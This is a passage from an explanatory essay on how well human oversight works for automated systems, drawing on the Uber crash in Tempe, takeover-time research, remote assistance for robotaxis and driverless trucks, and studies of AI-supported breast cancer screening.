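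| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did | Operator's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Had not yet detected the woman | Turns down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Down |
| 5.2 | 45 | Changed the class to "other" and assumed that the object was stationary | Down |
| 4.2 | 45 | Changed the class back to vehicle, still stationary | Down |
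| 3.9 | 45 | Predicted that the "vehicle" would drive along the next lane | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Changed the class to bicycle, stationary | Down |
| 2.5 | 45 | Predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane | Down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Changed the class to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Down |
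| 1.2 | 43 | Changed the class to bicycle, directly in the car's path, and held back the brakes | Down, then up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually | On the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengaged because the operator turned the wheel | On the road |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, and discarded those positions whenever the class changed. After each change, it therefore treated her as a new object and predicted that she would stand still or move along a lane. Uber's engineers had also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators regularly encountered them and practised for them on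 a closed course.

An operator watching the road would probably have seen the woman crossing it, because the streetlights were good enough and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice her and start braking. The range is wide because the car was coming out of a bend, where drivers tend not to look far outside their own lane. The car was on the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, and with hard braking it needed 2.1 seconds to stop. When the operator looked up, impact was about one second away.

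### An emergency plan that relied on the operator

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Uber had given its operator very little help. Whenever a situation required hard braking, the software delayed braking for one second to check whether the danger was real and to let the operator take over. It did not warn her when the delay began. If hard braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the car braked hard. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because the engineers had not programmed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

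Uber wanted to keep its car from braking hard for hazards that weren't there. Auto GCAS delays its pull-up for a similar reason, but only while it can still save the aircraft. Uber's car, however, could wait until it was too late to avoid the crash and then leave the operator to handle the emergency.

The delay probably made the impact much worse. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit the woman at about 23 mph instead of 39 if it had braked at the software's limit as soon as it recognised the emergency, and if the brakes had built up force as quickly as Uber later allowed.

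The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off when Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a dummy. For this emergency, the standard Volvo seems to have been safer without Uber's software.

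### Why the operator wasn't watching

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She had chosen to use a phone despite a company ban.

Uber had nevertheless put her in a job that people do badly. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times in all. Operators must have learned from most of those trips to expect nothing to happen. Her long distraction was an example of the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and the NTSB called it a typical effect of automation complacency.

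Uber had also removed a safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave that task to the driver, through a tablet, so that it could run more cars. The second employee could have spotted hazards and made it harder for the driver to watch television. The cars already had cameras pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Their occasional checks still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year, which suggests that the problem went well beyond one person.

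When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The NTSB considered these changes a start. Under them, the company has to maintain the operator's attention, and the operator is no longer the only defence if that attention lapses.

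Ordinary drivers with level 2 systems have no colleague or supervisor. The NTSB named inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After Williston, it asked six carmakers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and to alert them when they were not. A camera can help by detecting where the driver is looking. But a driver can look at the road without working out what is about to happen, and a camera is much less likely to detect that.

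### The fallback driver: how long a takeover takes

The driver of a level 3 car doesn't have to watch the road, so the car cannot rely on her to notice a problem. It has to detect that it is approaching its limits and alert her early enough for her to take over.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants to find out how long people need to take over. They measured from the request, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average takeover times for 520 sets of conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

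That standard deviation measures how much the averages differed from one another, not how much individual drivers differed. Drivers under the same conditions also varied, and they varied more when the average was longer. A car that allowed 2.72 seconds would leave a large share of drivers without enough time.

Many of the studies also compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what slows people down.

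| Condition that lengthened the takeover | Average increase (seconds) |
|---|---|
| A request that drivers could see but not hear or feel | 1.41 |
| More time available before the car reached its limit | 1.35 |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 |
| Having closed eyes before the takeover | 1.19 |
| Taking over for the first time instead of the second | 1.00 |
| Traffic nearby | 0.49 |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | 0.29 |

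The figures for visible requests, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain. Holding a device seems to matter more than looking at one because the driver has to put it down and move her arms. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted screen instead.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, although older people generally process information more slowly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover times often reflect how rushed drivers feel rather than how fast they can move. In one experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds on average to take over, presumably because they saw no reason to rush.

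Drivers who had to supervise the car were faster than drivers who did not. With other conditions held equal, the statistical model estimated 1.62 seconds for level 2 and 2.15 seconds for level 3 and above. Even these times would have used up much of the two to four seconds available in Tempe, and the participants knew they were being tested.

### Why a fast reaction may be a bad one

To take over, the driver has to notice the request, understand the situation, choose what to do, get her hands and feet into position and then act. Takeover time ends when she first acts, whether or not she has understood the situation. A driver who swerves into an occupied lane after 1.5 seconds therefore has a better takeover time than one who checks her mirrors and changes lane safely after six.

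Several experiments found that drivers with little time, or with a lot on their minds, responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Those with more time checked their mirrors and adjusted their position in the seat before taking over. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give drivers more notice rather than aim for short takeover times, since a short time may just mean that the situation was dangerous.

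It is less clear how much notice a driver needs to take over. One earlier review judged that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and another that ten seconds seemed adequate. UN Regulation No. 157, under which several countries approve level 3 systems, requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it starts to bring itself to a stop, unless it has a severe fault.

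Ten seconds may be too short for some drivers, even though it is nearly four times the average in the experiments. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can be hurt. Most tested each person more than once, and people were about a second faster the second time. Some left out participants who never reacted. A driver who has fallen asleep may be slower than anyone in the data. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot be used to estimate how likely a crash is or how much notice is safe.

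The car's ability to stop by itself is therefore as important as the ten seconds. If the driver does not respond, an approved car slows down and stops. Stopping is much better than driving on, though a stationary car in a motorway lane is also a hazard.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The long-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 metres, or five seconds' travel at that speed, so sensors with that range could not give ten seconds' notice of a stopped lorry. A level 3 car can give that much notice of problems it can predict, such as the end of the approved stretch of road or roadworks on its map. It has to deal with sudden obstacles itself, just as a car with nobody inside would, and Regulation No. 157 requires it to handle an imminent collision without waiting for the driver. The fallback driver is therefore useful only for problems that develop slowly.

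### The remote assistant: advice to a car that drives itself

Companies that run driverless vehicles still employ people to assist those vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how this works at Aurora, a maker of driverless trucks. If a truck meets something like an unusual road closure, it can send a request to a specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania, who reviews the situation and offers information or advice. The specialist cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and the truck follows the advice only if its software finds a safe way to do so.

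Interiano, who handles government relations for Aurora, was answering Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 about their remote staff. Markey published Interiano's letter together with one from May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles. May Mobility's assistants can suggest a driving choice or approve one that the vehicle has proposed outside its normal range of behaviour. An assistant who has to approve such a proposal is in the loop for that choice, although the software can still reject, adjust or delay what she suggests. She is out of the loop for everything else the vehicle does.

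Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, said that it does no remote driving, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). It said some of its US staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but had never done so outside training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies' answers.

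Remote driving and remote advice need different safeguards. A remote driver needs an up-to-date view and a fast connection at every moment, but an adviser can take longer to respond if the car is stopped or can operate safely on its own until the advice arrives.

### Can the car reject bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Federal investigators found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

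This case shows a weakness in the design, although one case cannot show how often this happens. A car can reject advice that conflicts with something it has detected, such as an instruction to drive forward when a person is standing in front of it. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer about something it could not work out itself. The software's check is therefore likely to be weakest on the questions for which the car most needs a person.

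The school bus case also raises the question of who should work as a remote assistant. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, and the company has told Congress that it has staff in the Philippines. The overseas assistants need a driving licence from the country where they work, but not an American one. Markey's office objects that they have not had to pass an exam on American road rules, and it asks whether the assistant in the school bus case had a US licence. The objection is reasonable when the advice depends on the rules where the car is driving, but a US licence matters less when the question is whether a plastic bag is blowing across the road.

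### Why the car has to reach a safe stop alone

Markey's office also collected figures for latency, the delay in communication between a vehicle and a remote assistant. A dash means its report gives no figure.

| Company | Average one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | – |
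| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard on how much delay is too much for a remote assistant's advice. It criticises Waymo for having an overseas connection that is two-thirds slower than its American one.

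The extra tenth of a second probably matters less than this comparison suggests. An assistant who receives a request has not been following the car, so she has to look at the pictures, work out where the car is and decide what to say, which is likely to take at least several seconds. Markey had asked the companies how long it takes from a car's request until a person begins to help, but the delays in the table cover only the signal's journey. For a car blocking a junction, the wait for a free assistant could be far longer than any of these delays.

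A remote assistant would be too slow for an emergency like the one in Tempe, however good the network. An operator in the car would have had two to four seconds there, and a remote assistant would have needed some of that time to see what was going on. The connection can also fail. A level 4 car therefore has to be able to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition without help, usually by pulling over and stopping. Several companies told Markey that their cars do this when they cannot communicate with an assistant in time. Interiano says that if nobody answers an Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway.

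Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can always find a safe place to stop by itself. A car that misreads its surroundings may also misjudge where it is safe to stop. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. A good design would send the request early, while the car can still reach a safe place to stop, so that an unanswered request delays the passengers but puts nobody in danger.

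Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together matters more than whether the assistant "drives". This is a fair test, and the school bus case would count against the combination whether the assistant or the software made the first mistake. But applying the test requires data on how often assistants help and how often they are wrong.

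All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. May Mobility said that its rate was constantly changing and that companies' figures were not comparable. The lack of comparability is a reason to agree on a common definition rather than withhold the figures. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced that he plans a bill that would set standards for delay and for the qualifications and location of remote staff, and would require companies to report.

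### How many cars can one person help?

The number of machines that one person can look after at once is called fan-out. A simple formula from robotics gives an upper limit:

fan-out = (time a vehicle runs unaided ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If each car drives for 60 minutes without help and then needs one minute of it, one remote assistant can handle at most 60 ÷ 1 + 1 = 61 cars. Each car occupies the assistant for one minute in every 61, so the assistant can reach this limit only if no two cars need help at the same time. If the help takes two minutes, the limit falls to 31.

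Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures to compare with the formula. As of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The number of moving cars per agent was probably lower, since not all the vehicles will have been on the road at once.

Waymo will not say how often its cars ask for help, but these figures limit how much they can receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week. Waymo's cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week and drove more than four million miles. If every agent were always helping one car, that would be at most about 1.8 minutes of help per ride, or one minute every 5.7 miles. Agents need some slack to answer quickly, so the real amount is presumably well below this. The cars do most of their driving without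 help, but the limit is consistent with anything from occasional requests to a short one on most rides.

In practice, an assistant could not handle 61 cars even on a quiet day, because some requests would overlap. Suppose that requests come at random and take varying amounts of time, with the same averages of 60 minutes between a car's requests and one minute to handle each. With 61 cars, each request would wait nearly six minutes on average. With 30 cars, the average wait would be about 50 seconds. Halving the number of cars cuts the wait by much more than half because the assistant is then free about half the time. Large teams that share all the requests can work closer to the limit, since any free assistant can take the next request.

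Sharing remote assistants between cars works much less well when one event causes many requests at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions around the city. Waymo later explained that its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked for confirmation first. The power cut caused so many of these requests that a backlog built up. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested, and Waymo suspended its service.

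The average of one request an hour would have been useless in planning for that evening. If all 61 cars in the earlier example sent a request in the same minute, the last would wait an hour for its minute of help, and the average wait would be half an hour, even if the assistant made no mistakes and took no longer than usual over each request.

A power cut also changes the numbers in the formula. A car that crosses one junction where the traffic lights are out soon reaches another. If it needs help every five minutes instead of every 60, one assistant can look after at most six cars. If the traffic is so confusing that each answer takes two minutes, the limit falls to three. Cars that stop to wait block the road for others, which may then send requests of their own.

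Stopping safely does not solve this problem, because hundreds of stopped cars can jam a city even if each had a good reason to stop. A company could keep extra staff on call, but it would have to get them to their desks within minutes and pay them for many days when nothing happens. It could also withdraw cars from an area as soon as requests start to pile up. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This reduces requests by removing some human checks, so it is an improvement only if the cars are nearly always right about when to go.

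## Breast cancer screening: when a second look by a person adds accuracy

The effect of a human check is easier to measure in breast cancer screening than on the road. Screening programmes record which women they recall for tests, which of those women have cancer, and which of the others develop it before their next appointment. Nobody needs an answer within seconds, so a radiologist has time to disagree with the software. Her role is mainly to correct errors, and researchers can count how many she corrects and how many she introduces.

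### How double reading works

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. Two radiologists independently examine four images, two of each breast. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with at least one senior colleague in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. Some women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for analysis.

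A radiologist may read hundreds of images a week, and in Germany the programme detects cancer in only about six of every 1,000 women screened. A second reader gives another chance to notice a cancer, but the benefit is smaller than it would be if the two readers' misses were unrelated. In that case, two readers who each missed 40 per cent of cancers would together miss only 16 per cent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures for 2011 to 2016, when the programme detected about 70 per cent of cancers with double reading. Some of the others probably grew after the screening, and some were probably too faint for either reader to notice. As with the Patriot radars, a second check helps most when it misses different cases from the first.

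Double reading also takes twice as many specialists, and many programmes are short of them. This is the main reason programmes bring in software, which scores how likely each examination is to show cancer and can mark suspicious areas.

| Arrangement | What happens to an examination with a low score | Radiologist's position |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading with machine advice | Two radiologists read it | In the loop for every examination |
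| Selective double reading | One radiologist reads it | In the loop for every examination |
| Software as a third reader | Two radiologists read it, and the software raises no objection | In the loop for every examination |
| Partial automation | The software clears it | Out of the loop for low scores, in the loop for the rest |

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tried the software as a third reader. The radiologists could not see its results, but a high enough score sent a case to the consensus conference even if both had passed it. The study also looked at replacing one of the two radiologists with the software. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the software found 4 per cent more cancers than double reading and led to 4 per cent fewer recalls.

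### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in south-west Sweden, which tested selective double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. 105,934 women took part and only 172 declined. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

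The software, Transpara, gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to look at the images before turning on the software's marks. The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1 per cent of examinations, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

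Radiologists therefore read every examination in MASAI. The software affected whether one or two radiologists read it, but never cleared a woman by itself.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published those results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

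| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among the recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
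| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, the radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial was also designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, and it did. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. This result is weaker than some headlines suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, for example, says that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12 per cent.

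AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may allow gentler treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were overdiagnosed and treated unnecessarily. The trial gives some reassurance about overdiagnosis, because the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless.

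The radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the 655 women the software had flagged as extra-high risk. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should have the final say. Recalling all of them would have sent about 400 more women for further tests. But these figures alone don't show that the radiologists were right, because some of the women they did not recall may have had cancer.

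MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with pairs of radiologists who did not. It gives good reason to think that one radiologist with AI support is enough for most examinations, at least in a programme like Sweden's. It doesn't show how much that radiologist contributes, because no group relied on the software alone.

### A test for whether review helps

Whether a person's review of a machine's output reduces errors depends on three quantities:

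- e is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong.
- c is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects.
- s is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

For each case, review removes e·c errors on average and adds (1 − e)s. It reduces the total if:

e·c > (1 − e)s

Suppose that the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases (e = 0.02), and that the reviewer corrects half of its errors (c = 0.5) but also overturns 3 per cent of its correct outputs (s = 0.03). In 1,000 cases the machine makes 20 errors, and the reviewer corrects 10 of them. She also overturns about 29 of the 980 correct outputs, so the total number of errors rises from 20 to about 39.

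She does so badly because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. To break even, she would have to overturn no more than about 1 per cent of the correct outputs. If the machine's error rate fell to 1 per cent, that limit would fall to about 0.5 per cent. A reviewer who was useful with an older machine can therefore do harm with a better one, even if her skill has not changed.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is wrong for cancer screening. A false alarm usually means some anxious days and further tests, whereas a missed cancer can be fatal. Suppose 8 of the 1,000 women have cancer, and the machine's 20 errors are 2 missed cancers and 18 false alarms. Suppose also that the reviewer corrects half of each kind of error and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of the correct outputs, both for women with cancer and for women without it.

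| Per 1,000 women | Machine alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 2 | 1.2 |
| False alarms | 18 | 38.2 |
| All errors | 20 | 39.4 |

The reviewer now finds about 0.8 more cancers and causes about 20 more false alarms. This increases the total number of errors, but the review is still worthwhile if missing a cancer is at least 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, which many people would accept.

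The answer can reverse again if she relies too much on the machine. If she caught only one in ten of the cancers it missed, she would find 0.2 more cancers and wrongly dismiss almost as many that it had found. Her review would then be justified only if a missed cancer were at least about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

Consensus conferences are one way to keep s low, because a single reader's suspicion is not enough to recall a woman. But colleagues can also talk a reader out of a correct suspicion.

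### People checking software, and software checking people

The German PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues provides real figures for this test. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination, but either could choose to use a viewer with AI support. The software tagged examinations as "normal" if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. If it rated an examination very suspicious but the radiologist finished reading it and saw nothing wrong, a "safety net" alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

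After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, while recalls fell slightly from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000. These estimates are less certain than MASAI's because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the harder ones. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

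PRAIM's data on disagreements between people and software are more useful. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, results differed greatly depending on whether a person corrected the software or the software corrected a person.

| | Radiologists doubted a "normal" tag | Software doubted a radiologist's "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Cases raised | 8,032 went to a consensus conference | The software showed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077 |
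| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
| False alarms for each cancer found | 94 | 1.7 |

Software alerts that prompted radiologists to reconsider led to ten times as many cancer detections and far fewer false alarms. Eisemann and colleagues write that without the alerts, the programme would have missed the 204 cancers found this way, though in some cases the other radiologist might have spotted the cancer.

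The radiologists found few cancers among the "normal" examinations mainly because there were few to find. The software applied the tag only when its confidence was high, in 154,891 examinations. In the terms of the test, e was very small, so even a perfect reviewer could have corrected very little.

Whether finding 20 cancers justified the effort depends on how one weighs missed cancers against false alarms. German double reading without AI support produces about six false alarms for each cancer it finds, so 94 per cancer is far more than the programme usually accepts. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged "normal". With two readings each, they spent roughly 170 hours reading for every cancer found, not counting any consensus conferences. They might find more cancers by spending those hours on difficult cases. But if the programme had not read these examinations,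 some of those 20 women would have learned of their cancer later.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared all these examinations alone. Detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, compared with 17.6 per cent when people read everything. Recalls would have been 15 per cent lower than without AI, and radiologists would have had 56.7 per cent fewer examinations to read. The calculation uses past cases and cannot include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

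The tags may also have made the radiologists less alert. In the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a report through the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had rated as normal, almost twice the rate in the AI group. The difference could come from how radiologists chose between viewers, or from chance, since the numbers are small. But it is what one would expect if people look less carefully at images already tagged as normal. If so, alert readers could have found more than 20 cancers.

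### Leaving low-risk examinations to the software

*Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes a 2020 study in which Swedish researchers used past mammograms to test a "no radiologist" stream that would clear women with low scores.

In a prospective study of 31,301 women, published in March 2026, a Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot compared standard double reading with a strategy in which Transpara cleared low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the share of women recalled rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent.

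In every 1,000 women, this strategy therefore found one more cancer and recalled about seven more women, six of them needlessly. That ratio of cancers to recalls is close to the one in ordinary German screening. The extra recalls must have come from the examinations that people still read, because the software cleared all the women whose low-risk examinations no radiologist read. Perhaps the software's marks drew attention to more harmless spots. The increase came from ordinary mammograms, while recalls and detection stayed stable for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional picture.

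This is better evidence for partial automation than the German calculation, but it doesn't settle whether clearing women without a human reader is safe in the long run. That depends on how many of the women cleared by the software later develop cancer, and how serious those cancers are. MASAI needed two years of follow-up to answer that kind of question. The Spanish team also called for work on the legal and ethical issues. If two radiologists miss a cancer, the woman can ask them what they saw, but it is less clear who would answer her if no person had read her images.

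### What wrong advice does to a reader

The formula treats c and s as fixed, but both depend on what the software shows the reader. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with radiologists of varying experience. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, significantly fewer ratings were correct among both inexperienced and experienced readers, so a hospital cannot rely on seniority as a safeguard.

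A newer experiment, by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, used a real commercial system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. In the 14 cases where the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without the software to 39 per cent with it. In the formula, showing readers the software's output nearly halved c for cancers the software had missed.

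Readers handled the software's false alarms much better. Among healthy women whose images it had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent. Readers can examine a mark and reject it, but they have no reason to look again when the software misses a cancer.

Eye-tracking showed that readers made slightly fewer and shorter fixations on images of the missed cancers when they used the software, at 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. This change is much smaller than the fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at the cancers nearly as much as they did without the software, but decided they were harmless because the software had not marked them.

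The experiment was small, and everybody used the software in the second round, so something else may have changed between rounds. The software was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in normal screening. This was necessary to study its errors with so few cases, but the results therefore cannot show whether the software does more harm than good overall. Even an ideal reader would sometimes follow wrong advice from a tool that is usually right. Judging the software in ordinary use requires weighing those mistakes against the cancers readers find with its help.

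The timing of the advice may matter. MASAI's readers looked at the image before they turned on the software's marks, and PRAIM's safety net appeared only after radiologists had reached a view. Both designs preserve some of the readers' independence. But in both studies readers could see the software's overall rating before they began. In MASAI this was deliberate, because Hernström and colleagues wanted readers to be more cautious about recalling women when scores were low and more suspicious when scores were high. This can reduce both unnecessary recalls and missed cancers, but only where the score is right.

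Dratsch suggested other safeguards in a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published his experiment. Software could show how probable each of its outputs is, hospitals could teach radiologists how the software reaches them, and radiologists should feel accountable for their own decisions. These proposals are reasonable but need testing, especially because a displayed probability can mislead a radiologist when it is high for a wrong output.

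### Dividing the cases between people and machines

If radiologists use machine advice badly, it may be better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the software. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined this option with 227 professional radiologists and past chest X-ray cases. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the software's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The history, which the software did not have, included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray.

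The software was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnoses improved when the predictions were highly confident and got worse when they were uncertain. The clinical history also improved diagnoses, so the radiologists could contribute something that the software lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes when combining the evidence. They gave the software's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent, although both relied on the same X-ray. Suppose a disease is as likely to be present as absent before anyone looks at the image. A shadow leads the radiologist to put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of disease, and the software puts them at 4 to 1. If these assessments were independent, the combined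 odds would be 12 to 1. But if both are based on the same shadow, the true odds may be little more than 4 to 1, and a radiologist who treats them as independent will be far too sure.

A radiologist who made only the first mistake would still be better off with the software than without it. The second mistake can leave her worse off, which explains how extra information can do harm.

The researchers then calculated who should diagnose each case, given the software's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the software alone, and seldom a radiologist who could see the prediction. In practice, the software would probably decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the uncertain ones to a radiologist without showing her its prediction. She could then add her own knowledge of the patient without counting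 the same evidence from the scan twice.

Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so this rule is limited by its measure of accuracy, the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. It also depends on how well radiologists use the AI's advice. If they had combined that advice correctly with their own information, many more patients would have been best served by a radiologist with AI support. Training might therefore change the rule, though the experiment did not show that training works.

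In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reached a similar conclusion from a meta-analysis of experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is that a person who is better than the AI is also likely to be better at telling when to ignore it. The combination typically fell short on decision-making tasks but looked more promising for creating content.

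Many of the tasks in the meta-analysis were artificial, and people who spend an hour on an unfamiliar task have little chance to learn when the machine is reliable. Agarwal and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they tested professionals with realistic software and real cases and still found no average gain. But their radiologists did not spend months using the system at work and learning which patients had been ill.

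MASAI's radiologists did get that kind of feedback. Among the first 80,000 women, AI support increased detection by 20 per cent, and by the end of the trial the increase was 29 per cent. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the software better and come to trust it more, although chance could also explain the difference.

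## Bail, credit and other decisions about people: when a person must answer for the result

A woman who attends breast screening mainly wants the right answer, and may not care much whether a person or a computer finds the cancer. Someone who faces jail or the loss of a benefit usually also wants things that a machine does not provide just by predicting well. He may want to explain his circumstances, hear why the decision went against him, ask for mercy and know who is responsible.

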